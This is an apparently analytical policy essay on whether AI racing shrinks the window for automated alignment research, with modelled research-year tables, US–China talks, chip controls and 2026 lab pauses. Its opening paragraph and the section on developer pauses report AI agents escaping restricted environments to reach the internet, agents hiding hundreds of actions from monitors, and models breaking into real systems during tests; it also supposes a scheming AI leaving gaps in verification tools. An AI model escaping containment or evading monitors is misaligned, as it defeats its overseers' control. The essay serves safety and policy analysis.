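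Protecting the weights is harder when the AI inside the company is good at hacking. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes tests that OpenAI ran in September 2026, in which its agents used previously unknown flaws to break out of restricted research environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws. METR and Redwood Research separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. None of these tests involved stolen weights, but a company can't be very confident of keeping other hackers out if it can't reliably contain its own agents in a research environment.

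### Does racing remove the window?

Critics of automated alignment research can argue that racing removes the period the plan depends on, when AI is useful and still safe to rely on. Companies rush through this period because it is also when AI is most valuable for getting ahead of competitors.

How much this matters depends on how fast capabilities advance and how long the leader can stop. Suppose the window covers as much progress in capabilities as human researchers would make in a year, and alignment research runs at ten times the human pace throughout. The table shows how many research-years of alignment work the leader completes.

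| Speed of capabilities research | Time to cross the window | No pause | One-month pause | Seven-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 months | 5.0 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| 10x | 5 weeks | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 50x | 1 week | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

In the earlier example of a six-month lead, a good handoff needed three research-years of preparation. At 2x, the leader would reach that without pausing. At 10x or 50x, a one-month lead would be too short, while a seven-month lead would be more than enough. So the critics are right if AI crosses the window in weeks and rivals are a month or less behind, but wrong if the leader has a six-month lead and is willing to use it.

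An American company can't use the seven-month American lead over China to slow down if another American company is three weeks behind it, unless the American companies slow down together, by agreement or because the government requires it. *America First* suggests that coordination among American labs might slow the frontier and still preserve their lead, partly because foreign open models may depend on American progress. It presents this as speculation and calls for measurements of that dependence.

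The race also matters less if safety methods need little compute and are easy to share. Suppose a careful company develops a training method that makes scheming much less likely and uses 2% of a rival's compute. If the company publishes the method and the rival adopts it, being overtaken is less dangerous. This won't help if the method works only after months of testing by careful people, or if it also makes the rival's models more capable.

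AI labour could also help to gain time. AIs could design tools for detecting secret training runs, check chip records, analyse the terms of a possible agreement and help officials anticipate objections. AI 2040, for example, relies on what Lawfare calls "tremendous transparency" between the United States and China about AI research, which would require a great deal of monitoring. AI could do much of it, provided that both countries trusted the AI.

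People would still have to negotiate the agreement and get it through their political systems. Suppose developing the verification tools takes eight months and negotiating takes four. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls from twelve months to just under five, which fits into a seven-month lead but not a one-month lead. Negotiators could save more time by starting before the window opens, when AI would help less but the talks wouldn't delay anyone. The AI's work would also be hard to trust, because a scheming AI would have a reason to leave gaps in any system meant to catch secret AI development.

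### Whether a careful leader has to race

Many people who worry about AI still think a careful company or country should move as fast as it can. They argue that a company in second place gains nothing by stopping, since the leader keeps going, and that only the leader can pause without immediately letting someone less careful make the decisive choices. So they think a careful developer should first get ahead and then use its lead for safety.

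People make this argument especially often about China. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

The main reply is that racing is an inefficient way to get a lead. If Chinese companies recover half of the American advantage by copying, every American advance also helps them. Blocking the copying could add about six months to the lead without making American AI more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from.

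ChinaTalk applies the same logic to release delays. If copying saves China about six months, and American companies delay releasing their models by another six months, the gap between the two countries' best models might barely change. That would protect the lead, but it wouldn't lengthen the window, because the American companies would keep advancing privately. To lengthen it, they would also have to stop scaling. A rival could still catch up to the paused model, but not by copying it.

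Ordinary safety measures would slow AI progress much less than a pause of several months at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that concrete safety proposals would reduce America's progress by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes testing or reporting rules because of China, but it does little to answer the same objection to a pause.

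Another problem with racing for a lead is that the reason to race never goes away. If every month matters when a company is six months ahead, every month will still matter, probably more, once the company has AI that can do alignment research. A company that intends to stop needs to decide in advance what will make it stop, and to let outsiders check that it stops. Otherwise, getting ahead could only make the dangerous stage arrive sooner.

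The replies are weaker when the rivals are American companies with similar amounts of compute. A careful company that slows down alone would lose its place within weeks, and cutting off Chinese copying wouldn't help, which is a strong argument for slowing down together. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks preparing that option makes sense, but warns that "pacing" could mean many different policies and that slowing progress would also delay its benefits.

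### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times to fix security problems. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The triggers were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks.

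Help Net Security reports that OpenAI used the pause to isolate untrusted code, restrict network access and expand monitoring. It also did smaller training runs to gather evidence about alignment before starting the largest one. But some alignment research seems to have lost time too. OpenAI had barred frontier models in its research clusters from any job that could execute code or reach the internet, and it was still moving safety and alignment work to secure systems when it announced the pause.

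OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, until 1 October, and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models. OpenAI again spent the time on containment, including the tests in which agents tried to escape. If frontier AI had kept working on alignment for those 11 days at a multiplier of 10, it would have completed 0.3 research-years. OpenAI probably got much less, because its best models were switched off for most purposes.

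Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests in August and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into real systems during tests. It described both measures in its announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause was narrow and did not stop work on making its models more capable.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for a few weeks without an agreement, but not that it would stop for months to do alignment research or that its rivals would wait. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. Security failures prompted all the pauses, whereas a company using AI for alignment research would need to stop scaling while its AI was still working well.

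Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, had already dropped the company's pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This rule makes sense for a single company, because pausing while behind may achieve little. But if every company adopted it and they were all a few weeks apart, none of them would pause. They could avoid this by each promising to stop if the others do, as long as they could check on one another.

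Some people building frontier AI have asked for such an arrangement. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter urged the US government to support international efforts to control the speed of automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the letter did not define how this would work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing progress to give the world an extra year or two. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to training, and checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. His proposal would go beyond China's current rules, which give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development, according to the Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

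A two-year delay would add little more than two research-years if it came before AI could do much of the research, but 20 research-years if it came when AI was making research 10 times faster, which is close to the low end of the LessWrong estimate. Checkpoints tied to capabilities could place the delay at that later stage, provided the tests detect the capability in time and the company actually stops.

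### What US–China talks imply for a pause

Neither government accepted the call to slow down. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, says on the podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In Washington, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* quotes him and a Chinese industry expert, who predicted that no company would really slow down because each wants only the others to.

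The two governments nevertheless agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to handle warnings about serious incidents, such as an AI agent accidentally shutting down a hospital. Each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

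The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. But he also said the agreement would not affect competition over the technology and that American labs needed to keep their lead, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

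None of this would let either country verify that the other had stopped training more capable models. If a company reached the window soon, the length of its pause would therefore depend on its lead over American rivals, or on America's lead over China if those rivals stopped too. An incident channel could still let Washington warn Beijing about a dangerous failure, which might persuade Chinese leaders to slow down for their own safety.

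New chip controls may lengthen America's lead over China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Tencent has already warned that training will slow. But the largest Chinese companies have stockpiles, others may find new places to rent, and the controls give China more reason to build its own chips.

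Tom's Hardware suggests that these restrictions and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Compared with seven months, that would allow two more months of pause, enough for about 1.7 research-years of work at a multiplier of 10 and 17 at 100. American companies would gain that research only if they all stopped scaling at the same time and kept their AI researchers working on alignment, but Bessent's stated aim is for them to stay ahead.
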